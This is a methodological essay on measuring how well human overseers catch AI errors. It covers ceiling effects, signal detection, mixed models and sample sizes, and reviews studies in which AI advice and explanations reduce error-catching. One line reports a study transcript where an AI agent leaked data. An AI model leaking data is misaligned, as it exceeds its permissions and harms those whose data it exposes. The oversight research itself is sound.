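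Normalised gain also treats gains and losses unequally. Nobody can have a normalised gain above 1, but someone who falls from 95% to 80% has one of −3, and someone who starts at 100% has an undefined one because the formula divides by zero. Learning Subwiki's *Gain score* distinguishes the average of individual normalised gains from the normalised gain of the averages, and the two can have opposite signs. If one overseer goes from 50% to 70% and another from 95% to 90%, their normalised gains are 0.40 and −1.00, which average −0.30. But their average score rises from 72.5% to 80%, a normalised gain of 0.27. A report that gives "the average normalised gain" without specifying which could be describing either an improvement or a decline.

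*Performance gap recovered* is a similar measure from research on weak-to-strong generalisation. In those experiments, researchers train a strong AI model on answers from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. They then ask how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers has closed. For overseers, it would be

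performance gap recovered = (score with tool − score without) / (upper limit − score without)

The upper limit can be below 100%, which is sensible when the available information doesn't allow perfect decisions.

Both ratios become unstable when the gap is small. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 3 points with a standard error of 2. If the gap is exactly 5 points, the tool has recovered 60% of it, with a standard error of 40 percentage points and a 95% interval from about −18% to 138%. If the gap is 20 points, it has recovered 15%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The gain is 1.5 standard errors from zero in both cases, even though recovering 60% of the gap sounds far more impressive.

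In practice the gap is uncertain too, and the score without the tool affects both the gain and the gap. If chance lowers that score by 2 points, the gain becomes 5 and the gap 7, so the tool seems to recover 71% of the gap. If chance raises it by 2 points, the gain becomes 1 and the gap 3, so the tool seems to recover only 33%. Researchers should report the gain, the gap and their uncertainties before any ratio, and leave out the ratio if the gap could plausibly be zero.

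### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to test the cases on a few people first. Among the articles Liu and Wang reviewed, 27% of those using t-tests and 20% of those using ANOVA dealt with ceiling or floor effects by changing the experiment, often by dropping measures that had shown the problem in a pilot. A pilot uses up participants, and a small one gives imprecise estimates of difficulty. With ten reviewers, the estimated success rate on a case that 80% of people get right has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

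Including both easy and hard cases makes it less likely that a whole group will score near the floor or ceiling, but fewer of the cases will then match any one overseer's skill. In a simple log-odds model, a case that an overseer has a 95% chance of getting right provides only about a fifth as much information about that overseer's skill as a case with a 50% chance. A study whose cases vary widely in difficulty may therefore need more of them.

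Researchers can also analyse individual decisions instead of total scores. An *item-response model* estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each case together. A simple version with a tool is

log-odds of a correct decision = skill − difficulty + effect of the tool

A logistic model accounts for the compression of scores near 100%, but using one doesn't prove that log-odds are the right scale. Someone who gets every case right has no finite skill estimate unless the model includes an assumption about how skill varies between people. The model also needs many decisions, and its results are harder to explain to a manager than a percentage.

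Log-odds models can create interactions of their own. von Hippel and Schuetze give an example in which a treatment shifts an underlying trait by the same amount in two groups that start with the same average. Because the trait varies more in one group, the share of people above a threshold rises by about 30% in one group and 10% in the other. A standard logistic model would show an interaction. More flexible models allow for unequal variation but are more complicated to fit.

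If the outcome is a continuous score with a cap, a *Tobit model* estimates what the scores would have been without the cap. *Analysing outcome variables with floor effects due to censoring* examines a version for trials that measure the same people repeatedly, which would suit a study that follows overseers for months. In Liu and Wang's simulations, Tobit regression worked well when the groups had equal spreads, but its false-positive rate was 11.4% in the condition where the ordinary t-test's was 33.3%. Liu and Wang's correction, which estimates each group's spread separately, kept the rate near 5% or below. Both methods assume that the uncapped scores follow a normal distribution, which researchers can't check above the cap.

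Simulation can help show whether a ceiling explains a disappointing result. Šimkovic and Träuble used it in a dispute over a 2008 experiment, in which people judged wrongdoing less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such difference, and the original researcher blamed a ceiling, because more participants had chosen the most extreme rating than in the original. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated the original effect with ceilings as strong as those in the replication and concluded that the ceilings were very unlikely to have hidden it. A team that blames a ceiling for its tool's failure could run the same check.

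Researchers should always publish the raw success rates for each group with and without the tool. This takes very little effort and lets readers calculate the result on any scale. The raw rates don't show which scale is right, so researchers should choose the main one before they see the data, based on the decision the study is meant to inform.

### Cases chosen because a model failed them

Keeping only the cases that an AI model got wrong can avoid a ceiling, but it introduces regression to the mean again, this time among cases instead of people. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of 800 easy cases and 50% of the time on each of 200 hard ones. One run produces about 140 failures, 40 of them on easy cases. If the model is run again on those 140 cases, it will get about 88 right. Its score on them rises from 0% to about 63% even though the model hasn't improved. The same happens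 if researchers keep the cases that pilot reviewers got wrong and use the pilot as the baseline. They need a new baseline on the selected cases, or a control group that judges those cases without the tool.

Answer-key errors are also overrepresented in such a set. If the official answer is wrong for 10 of the 1,000 cases, a model that usually gives the true answer will be marked wrong on most of them. Those cases would then make up about 6% of the selected set instead of 1%, and a tool that helped overseers find the true answers to them would be penalized.

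If reviewers see the model's original failed answers, the model's score cannot recover, because those answers stay wrong. But a reviewer who rejected everything would then score 100%, so researchers have to add correct answers, often enough to make up half of the set. In real work, errors may be much rarer. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of wrong answers and accept 90% of right ones. Their accuracy is 80% when half of the answers are wrong and 89% when only 5% are. Researchers who know the real error rate can recalculate accuracy this way, but this is valid only if reviewers check just as carefully when they rarely find a mistake.

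## Whether one accuracy figure can describe oversight

An overseer's accuracy is an average of two rates, weighted by how often the AI is wrong:

accuracy = (share of AI outputs that are wrong × error-catching rate) + (share that are right × share of those the overseer also gets right)

If a tool raises people's accuracy when the AI is right but lowers it when the AI is wrong, their average accuracy may hardly change. Explanations tended to help and hurt people in this way in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews and law-school questions. A newer study measured both accuracy rates on tasks closer to AI oversight.

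### Small net changes, large opposite ones

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Three people judged each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as a committee's answer.

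One condition had no AI. In another, called Top-N, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. In the third, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| | No AI | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
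|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Error-catching rate, Sonnet's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Error-catching rate, Gemini's errors | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% | |
| Accuracy where Gemini was right | about 78% | | about 89% |

(People in the first condition never saw the model's answer, so "catching" an error there means that their own answer would have corrected it.)

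Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%. With Top-N, the committee's accuracy fell by 16.1 points where Sonnet was wrong and rose by 7.3 points where it was right:

0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 = −5.6 + 4.8 = −0.8 points

The committees lost over two-fifths of their ability to correct the model, but someone who saw only the −0.8 would probably conclude that the assistance did very little. The same calculation for the subtasks gives a gain of 2.0 points, which looks like a modest success despite a similar loss in the ability to correct the model.

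The rationales seem to have drawn people towards the model's top answer, even though nothing on the screen marked it as such. On the deception questions, when the top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these questions, a user asked an assistant about eating disorders in "my demographic", and the assistant's answer assumed that the user was male. When it was then asked about the user's gender, the assistant replied that it had no such information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which was the official answer. The Top-N list included the rationale that the assistant had truthfully stated what it didn't know, and two of the three assisted raters accepted it.

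An organisation that combines human and AI judgements also has less to gain with the Top-N committee, because its members repeat more of Sonnet's mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided committee would be right on 78.0% of the questions. Replacing the unaided committee with the Top-N committee lowers that figure to about 72%. But nobody knows how to choose that well. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and assistance, and even the best rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

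Voting also helps less when raters make the same mistakes. On the held-out questions about world cultures, Top-N raised the average accuracy of individual raters from 60.2% to 66.9%, but raised the accuracy of committees only from 71.0% to 71.6%. An accuracy figure is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it describes individual raters or committees.

### How far to trust these figures

The researchers ran the conditions as separate recruitment studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Some of the differences may therefore come from who signed up, and the researchers call the comparisons observational. They also tested each kind of assistance with only one model, so a difference between Top-N and the subtasks could equally come from the difference between Sonnet and Gemini.

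The intervals around the error-catching rates account for chance in which questions were chosen, but not in which people took part. This matters most for the robot tasks, where 11 people made all 1,920 unaided judgements. On unsafe plans that spelled out their steps, accuracy was 89.7% without AI, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with the subtasks. A few unusually strict people in the unaided group could account for much of the difference.

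"Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On two of the eight datasets, which contain 1,527 of the questions, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when they assisted people. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably because people were reading worse advice than you would expect from Sonnet's official score.

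Some of the model's apparent errors may also be errors in the answer key, since the researchers accepted datasets with up to 10% of labels wrong. On one transcript where raters seemed to have over-relied on the model's verdict of "suspicious", the researchers found that the verdict was correct because the AI agent had leaked the data.

Finally, the assistance supplied both answers and reasons, and the comparison group had neither, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers. It also didn't show people the model's internals, which might affect them differently.

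The central pattern probably holds despite these problems. When Shi and colleagues analyzed individual raters instead of committees and weighted every dataset equally, accuracy still fell where the model was wrong (by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 with the subtasks) and rose where it was right (by 10.7 and 17.5 points, respectively).

### How often the AI errs, and what a miss costs

The researchers wanted tasks that left both people and models something to contribute, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The AI's error rate in this study therefore reflects their choice of tasks, and a deployed system may be wrong far less often.

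Suppose the two effects of Top-N stayed the same while the AI's error rate e changed. The change in accuracy would be

7.3 × (1 − e) − 16.1 × e

which is zero when e is 7.3/23.4, or about 31%. Below that, the same assistance raises accuracy. The study's own rate of 34.7% was slightly above the line, which is why accuracy fell.

| AI's error rate | Change in accuracy | Extra AI errors missed, per 1,000 cases | Fewer mistakes on correct AI answers, per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
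|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | −0.8 points | 56 | 48 | 0.9 |
| 20% | +2.6 points | 32 | 58 | 1.8 |
| 5% | +6.1 points | 8 | 69 | 8.6 |
| 1% | +7.1 points | 2 | 72 | 45 |

The error-catching rate falls from 36.7% to 20.6% in every row. A team that tested this tool on a system with a 5% error rate would correctly report a 6-point gain in accuracy, but overseers would let through 8 more bad outputs in every 1,000.

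Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The last column shows how many times worse a missed error must be than a mistake on a correct output before the tool does more harm than good. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, approving a bad order cost 3.75 times as much as blocking a good one of the same value. At that ratio, Top-N would do more good than harm only if the AI erred on fewer than about 11% of cases. For an agent that can wipe a database, the ratio might be in the thousands.

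The same results can favor or count against the subtasks, depending on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Per 1,000 questions, the subtasks led to about 53 more missed errors and 73 fewer mistakes on correct answers. That is a net gain of 20 if all mistakes count the same, but a net loss of about 32 if each missed error counts double.

This arithmetic assumes that the two effects stay fixed, but they may change, because the questions came from datasets that are hard for models and because people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong.

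### Sensitivity and threshold

If a tool leads people to catch fewer bad outputs and pass more good ones, it may have made them worse at telling good outputs from bad, or it may only have made them less willing to object. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two possibilities.

In the theory, every output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions made by bad and good outputs, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves with the same spread, then

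sensitivity = z(share of bad outputs rejected) − z(share of good outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Raising the threshold lowers both shares and leaves the sensitivity unchanged. Only an increase in sensitivity means that the overseer has become better at telling good from bad.

In the robot tasks, people with Top-N refused fewer of the detailed unsafe plans (81.2%, down from 89.7%) but accepted more of the safe ones. If unaided people had accepted 80% of the safe plans, for example, a higher threshold for refusing, with unchanged sensitivity, would have raised that to about 89%. A smaller rise would mean that people had become worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, and a larger rise would mean that they had become better. The fall in refusals is bad for safety in all of these cases, but the remedy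 depends on the cause. Instructions or incentives may correct the threshold, while a loss of sensitivity calls for a better tool.

Hossain and colleagues' consent ledger changed both reviewers' threshold for refusing requests and their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell violating requests from harmless ones. Reviewers refused more harmless and more violating requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. If only the threshold had changed, the extra refusals of harmless requests would imply a rise in the catch rate from 45.0% to about 57%, but it rose to 75.8%. The rest of the improvement is a gain in sensitivity, though with 120 violating and 120 harmless decisions per group, the rough 95% interval for that gain runs from about 0 to 1.1.

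*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant gain. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. These results don't show that explanations did no harm when the advice was wrong, and the paper warns against taking them as a sign that people could better tell good advice from bad. If explanations had only lowered people's threshold for accepting advice, overriding would have fallen to about 35%, which is well within the margin of error of the observed 37.7%.

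The table below applies the formula to all three studies, counting an answer that contradicts the AI as a rejection.

| | Wrong AI outputs rejected | Right AI outputs rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, no explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 |
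| Shi and colleagues, no AI (Sonnet's answers) | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.38 |
| Shi and colleagues, Top-N | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 |
| Shi and colleagues, no AI (Gemini's answers) | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 |

By this calculation, the subtasks barely changed sensitivity, and a greater readiness to agree with Gemini would account for nearly all of the loss in error-catching. Top-N appears to have lowered sensitivity as well. These values are crude for the complementarity study because many of its questions had more than two possible answers, so a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. Some of Top-N's decline in sensitivity may also come from the factual questions, where it gave worse advice than the model's official answers. The formula works best for simple decisions to accept or reject, and even then, pooling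 people with different thresholds tends to understate their sensitivity.

Explanations can also shift the threshold in the other direction. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had people review an AI's guesses about whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Explanations that highlighted gendered words made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than explanations that highlighted job-relevant words, but did not make their overrides more accurate.

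### What happens when errors are rare

The best threshold depends on how common bad outputs are and on the costs of the two mistakes. An overseer who wants to minimise the total cost should reject an output when the evidence favours "bad" over "good" by more than

(share good / share bad) × (cost of rejecting a good output / cost of missing a bad one)

Here is what that rule implies for one overseer with a sensitivity of 1.5 throughout.

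| Situation | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of outputs bad, equal costs | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 5% bad, equal costs | 11% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5% bad, a miss costs ten times as much | 63% | 12% | 87% |

In the second row, this overseer does what an employer who rewards accuracy is asking for, and catches one in nine bad outputs. Their accuracy is only a fraction of a percentage point above the 95.0% that anyone could get by approving everything. In the third row, accuracy is much lower, but the oversight is much better if misses really are that harmful.

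In many experiments, half of the AI's outputs are wrong, and participants who know this have good reason to set a low threshold for flagging an output. The same people could catch a much smaller share of errors at work with the same skill, so a catch rate measured when 50% of outputs are wrong may be too optimistic for a job where 5% are. Sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, should carry over better if people pay the same attention.

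Rejections are also less reliable when bad outputs are rare. Suppose overseers reject 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. When half of the outputs are bad, seven out of eight rejections are justified. When 5% are bad, 1,000 outputs produce 35 justified rejections and 95 unjustified ones, so nearly three in four rejections are false alarms. An overseer whose colleagues keep complaining about blocked work will probably start to approve more outputs.

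### When the advice and the explanation can each be wrong

So far "the AI was wrong" has meant that its answer was wrong, but an explanation can contain true or false statements whether or not the answer is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured the correctness of both. 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with only the AI's suggested finding, 20 with the finding and a heatmap over the image, 20 with the finding and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

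| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Convincing: it supports a good decision | Confusing: it can put people off good advice |
| **Advice wrong** | Misleading: it supports a bad decision | Revealing: it can expose the mistake |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy with written explanations was 7.3 points lower than with written explanations and heatmaps together, and 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations led to higher accuracy than the other two displays, by 5.7 and 6.6 points. Both results fit a general tendency to agree with the AI when it explains its advice in writing. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time with written explanations, compared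 with an average of 63.8% with the other displays. They also liked written explanations best.

The misleading cell, where the advice is wrong but the explanation is relatively accurate, deserves the most attention from people who build these tools. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung and then attribute it to bleeding that isn't there. In this cell, written explanations made people about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. Improving the factual quality of the text without improving the diagnosis could therefore lead people to catch fewer errors.

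Combining text with heatmaps looked promising when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, as people shown both were 6.3 points more accurate than people shown neither. But overseers can't choose to see only such cases. Kayser and colleagues also selected the X-rays so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, although wrong advice naturally tends to come with worse explanations. Their averages depend on this artificial mix, just as an accuracy figure depends on an artificial error rate. The results for each combination of advice and explanation quality are therefore more useful than the overall average.

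### Narratives and productive overrides

In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals with no AI, with a bare recommendation to accept or reject, or with a recommendation and a fluent written narrative justifying it. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when the recommendation was to reject. The narratives increased compliance, but decisions were no better than with the bare recommendations.

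Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the research on this loss: "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override occurs when a person correctly goes against a flawed recommendation, so the rate of productive overrides is the error-catching rate. The evaluators with narratives rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. That is usually the more serious mistake at this stage, because a weak proposal that advances is reviewed again, while a good one that is rejected gets no further consideration.

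The drop in overrides is better established than the reason for it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, linked deeper engagement with some of the AI's rejections to more overrides, especially when the AI provided a narrative. People decide for themselves how closely to read, so any such link may reflect differences between readers more than the effect of the text. The result for decision quality also changed between versions. In the conference paper, both AI conditions beat unaided screening, but according to Wright, the later version finds an improvement only for recommendations without a narrative.

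*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that narratives made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions but did not substantially change people's accuracy, however persuasive the narratives were. It found only preliminary evidence that the most persuasive narratives did harm.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers describe the goal as *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The two conditional rates measure this directly, but they give people no credit for having needed the advice. If people answer once before they see the AI's output and once after, researchers can calculate two more specific rates:

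- among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer

Comparing overseers' answers before and after they see the advice separates people who never knew the answer from people who knew it and gave it up. Many of the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study gave up correct answers. But answering first may change how people treat the advice.

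Noticing an error is also different from fixing it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people checked an AI's solutions to mathematical word problems. The experiment scored how often they correctly classified a solution as right or wrong, and separately how often their feedback on a wrong solution led the AI to a correct one. The first score is enough to assess an overseer who only approves or refuses work, but assessing one who sends work back requires both.

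Overseers may also decline to decide, and accuracy is a poor measure when they do. A reviewer who decides 60 of 100 cases, gets 54 of them right, and refers the other 40 to a senior colleague has an accuracy of 90% if we ignore the 40 and 54% if we count them as failures. Neither figure shows whether the reviewer referred the right cases.

AI advice seems to affect this choice strongly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped, but people with AI still declined much less often than those without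 it. Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments measure only the first of the two rates in an accuracy figure, and can't show whether access to the AI is harmful overall. But they suggest that a study of oversight should include an option to escalate and report how often people use it when the AI is wrong.

Researchers still need to find assistance that raises sensitivity instead of agreement. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. In the heart-sound study, however, the physicians who had to do this were less accurate than the others once the AI failed completely. Shi and colleagues argue that both ideas need testing on errors that the model makes with confidence. A system that sends people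 only the cases the model is unsure about would never show them those errors.

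## How many overseers and how many cases are enough

Suppose 25 people with a tool and 25 without it each judge the same 20 cases, giving 1,000 judgements. If these judgements were independent, each with about a 70% chance of being right, the difference in accuracy between the groups would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.9 percentage points.

The 1,000 judgements aren't independent. A skilled overseer tends to be right about many cases, so 20 judgements from one person are less informative about overseers in general than one judgement from each of 20 people. Cases cause the same problem. If the tool happens to expose exactly what is wrong with invoice 7, then all 25 people who have the tool do well on that invoice because of the same piece of luck. With the abilities in the running example, and a tool whose effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15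 points, the real standard error is about 5 points, so the 1,000 judgements give about a third as much information as 1,000 independent ones would.

### People and cases are both samples

In a *crossed design*, many people judge many of the same cases, and the researcher wants conclusions that hold for other people and other cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out the statistical model for it. For person i and case j, it amounts to

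result = average + ability of i + ease of j + tool × (average effect + extra effect for i + extra effect for j) + everything else

Statisticians call this a *mixed model* because it combines the tool's average effect, which is fixed, with quantities that vary randomly across people and cases.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces the error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| People's ability | Some reviewers are better at everything | More people, or testing each person in both conditions |
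| Ease of cases | Some forbidden requests are obvious | More cases, or using each case in both conditions |
| Tool's effect on different people | Careful readers benefit more | More people |
| Tool's effect on different cases | The display exposes some problems and not others | More cases |
| Everything else | Lucky guesses | More judgements of any kind |

If every person works in both conditions and every case appears in both, ability and ease cancel out, which leaves

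variance of the estimated effect = (variance of effect between people / number of people) + (variance of effect between cases / number of cases) + (4 × variance of one judgement / number of judgements)

Adding people shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If the tool's effect varies across cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with 20 cases can't fall below 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, however many people take part.

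A standard deviation of 15 points in the tool's effect across cases seems realistic, although with an average effect of 5 points and a bell curve it means that the tool does harm on more than a third of cases. Shi and colleagues' Top-N assistance raised accuracy by 7.3 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 16.1 where it was wrong, and this contrast alone implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The effect also depends on the difficulty of the case. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy and medium ones.

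Many researchers average each person's judgements and then compare the averages, which allows for differences between people but not between cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the resulting biases as substantial. Suppose the tool in the running example has no average effect, but its effect varies between cases by 15 points. With the same 20 cases and 106 people in each group, this analysis would find a significant difference about 36% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 people in each group, the figure rises to about 74%, because the larger study measures the peculiarities of its 20 cases more precisely.

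In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. People were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. The researchers note that their data are clustered, yet they tested this gain as if it came from 3,544 independent pairs of judgements, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the benefit of the AI's help had a standard deviation of 15 points between cases, the standard error with only 15 cases would be about 3.9 points, and the 6.8-point gain would no longer be significant. The study is therefore solid evidence that the AI's suggestions helped people judge these 15 students, but much weaker evidence that they would help with other students.

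For other questions in the same study, Spillner and colleagues used mixed models that let people and cases differ in their averages, but not in how much an explanation affected them. Variation in that effect matters most here. A model that includes it is roughly `correct ~ tool + (tool | person) + (tool | case)` in the statistics program R, and researchers would normally fit a logistic version for right-or-wrong decisions.

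Repeating a study with new people but the same cases won't reveal the problem either. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs a new and often larger sample of cases.

### Sample sizes for the running example

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real and has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the ordinary 0.05 threshold, a study with separate groups needs

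people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of a score / effect²

In the running example, a 20-case score has a variance of about 169, of which 64 comes from real differences in ability and 105 from error. To detect an effect of 5 points, the study needs about 106 people per group, or 212 altogether. It needs a few more because the tool spreads scores out slightly in this example. Adjusting for a 20-case pre-test would reduce the number to about 90 per group, but everyone would judge twice as many cases.

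If each person works in both conditions, the variance of a person's gain is 25 + 105 + 105 = 235. The study then needs about 74 people in total, even though individual gains have low reliability.

These figures leave out variation in the tool's effect between cases. If separate groups judge the same 20 cases and the effect varies by 15 points between cases, power cannot exceed about 30%, even with a million people. The table shows how many people the other design needs when each person judges 40 cases from a shared pool, 20 in each condition.

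| Different cases in the pool | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40 | Impossible (power never exceeds about 55%) |
| 80 | 630 |
| 100 | 250 |
| 200 | 114 |
| 400 | 90 |
| New cases for every person | 74 |

Going from 100 cases to 200 cuts the number of people needed by more than half, without giving anyone more work. Judd and colleagues think many researchers wrongly expect extra participants to guarantee enough power. They cite one research field where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or objects being judged.

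Giving everyone different cases gives the most statistical power for a fixed amount of work per person, but 74 people would need 2,960 cases, and somebody would have to establish the right answer to each. As a compromise, Judd and colleagues suggest dividing people into groups that each get their own set of cases. For example, 30 people who give 15 responses each could all see the same 15 cases, or form three groups of ten and cover 45.

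Researchers can also choose similar cases, but then their conclusions apply only to cases of that kind. It is often better to fix the share of wrong AI outputs in advance and estimate the tool's effect on right and wrong outputs separately. This removes one large source of variation without restricting the kinds of cases studied.

Only cases where the AI is wrong count toward the error-catching rate, so estimating it takes more people than estimating accuracy. Suppose a tool raises this rate from 40% to 50%, and people's true rates vary by 8 points. A study with separate groups needs about 105 people per group if each person sees four wrong outputs. It needs nearly 400 per group if each person sees only one, as they would in 20 cases with a realistic error rate of 5%.

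By these standards, many published studies are very small. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged four answers with each display. Even without variation between cases, an effect would have to be about 25 points for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed difference was about 4 points. The human auditing game described earlier used a single target model, so adding more teams would still have shown only how well people could audit that model.

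### What it costs to test the same people twice

Testing everyone in both conditions reduces the number of people needed in the running example from 212 to 74. But people learn the task and get tired during a study, and they may apply what they learned from the tool when they work without it.

*Counterbalancing* means that half the people use the tool in the first block and the other half use it in the second. Suppose practice adds 3 points to everyone's score in the second block and the tool's true effect is 5 points. People who get the tool second appear to gain 8 points and people who get it first appear to gain 2, so the average is 5, the true effect. Fatigue cancels in the same way if it affects both orders equally.

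Averaging the two orders doesn't cancel carry-over. Suppose the tool teaches people what to look for, and those who use it first keep 4 of its 5 points after they stop using it. Their measured gain is only 1 point, while people who use the tool second gain the full 5. The average is 3, so the study underestimates the tool's effect by 2 points because the first group kept what they learned. In general, the error is half the carry-over. Researchers who suspect carry-over can discard the second block, but that leaves 37 people in each of two separate groups and reduces the power from 80% to about 38%.

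An adviser's track record can also affect how people judge later cases. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model that was always right, right half of the time, or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

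An overseer who has just spent an hour with a tool and knows it was good will probably treat the next display differently. Withholding feedback seems to reduce this carry-over, but it also prevents people from learning when to trust the tool, and most of the tool's value may depend on that learning. For a tool that people need to learn, I expect separate groups to be worth the extra overseers they require.

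Studies need to counterbalance the cases as well as the order. When Jones and colleagues piloted their 30 questions, half had success rates between 38% and 58%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. If people always see one set of 20 such cases with the tool and another set without it, chance differences in difficulty alone give the comparison a standard error of about 4.7 points, nearly as large as the effect in the running example. Swapping the sets for half of the people removes this error.

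### When "no significant difference" means very little

Data that give a non-significant result are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the Top-2 aid on 122 questions. Where the AI was wrong, the aid raised people's accuracy by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +12.7. The paper describes this as "no meaningful gain", but the interval includes gains more than twice as large as the one in the running example.

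Where the AI was right, the aid significantly raised accuracy, by 17.4 points, and the paper takes the contrast as a sign of over-reliance. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ. The gap between them is 12.1 points, and if the two estimates are independent, its interval runs from about −2 to +26. Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, but the study needed to test the difference directly.

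To show that a tool isn't worth having, researchers need to define the smallest effect that would make it worth having. That threshold depends on the tool's drawbacks. TreeSHAP, for example, made the fraud analysts almost a third slower than they were with the AI's score alone, so an employer might reasonably want a gain of several points to justify using it.

An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out effects larger than this margin in either direction. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one checking that any benefit is smaller than the margin and the other that any harm is. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

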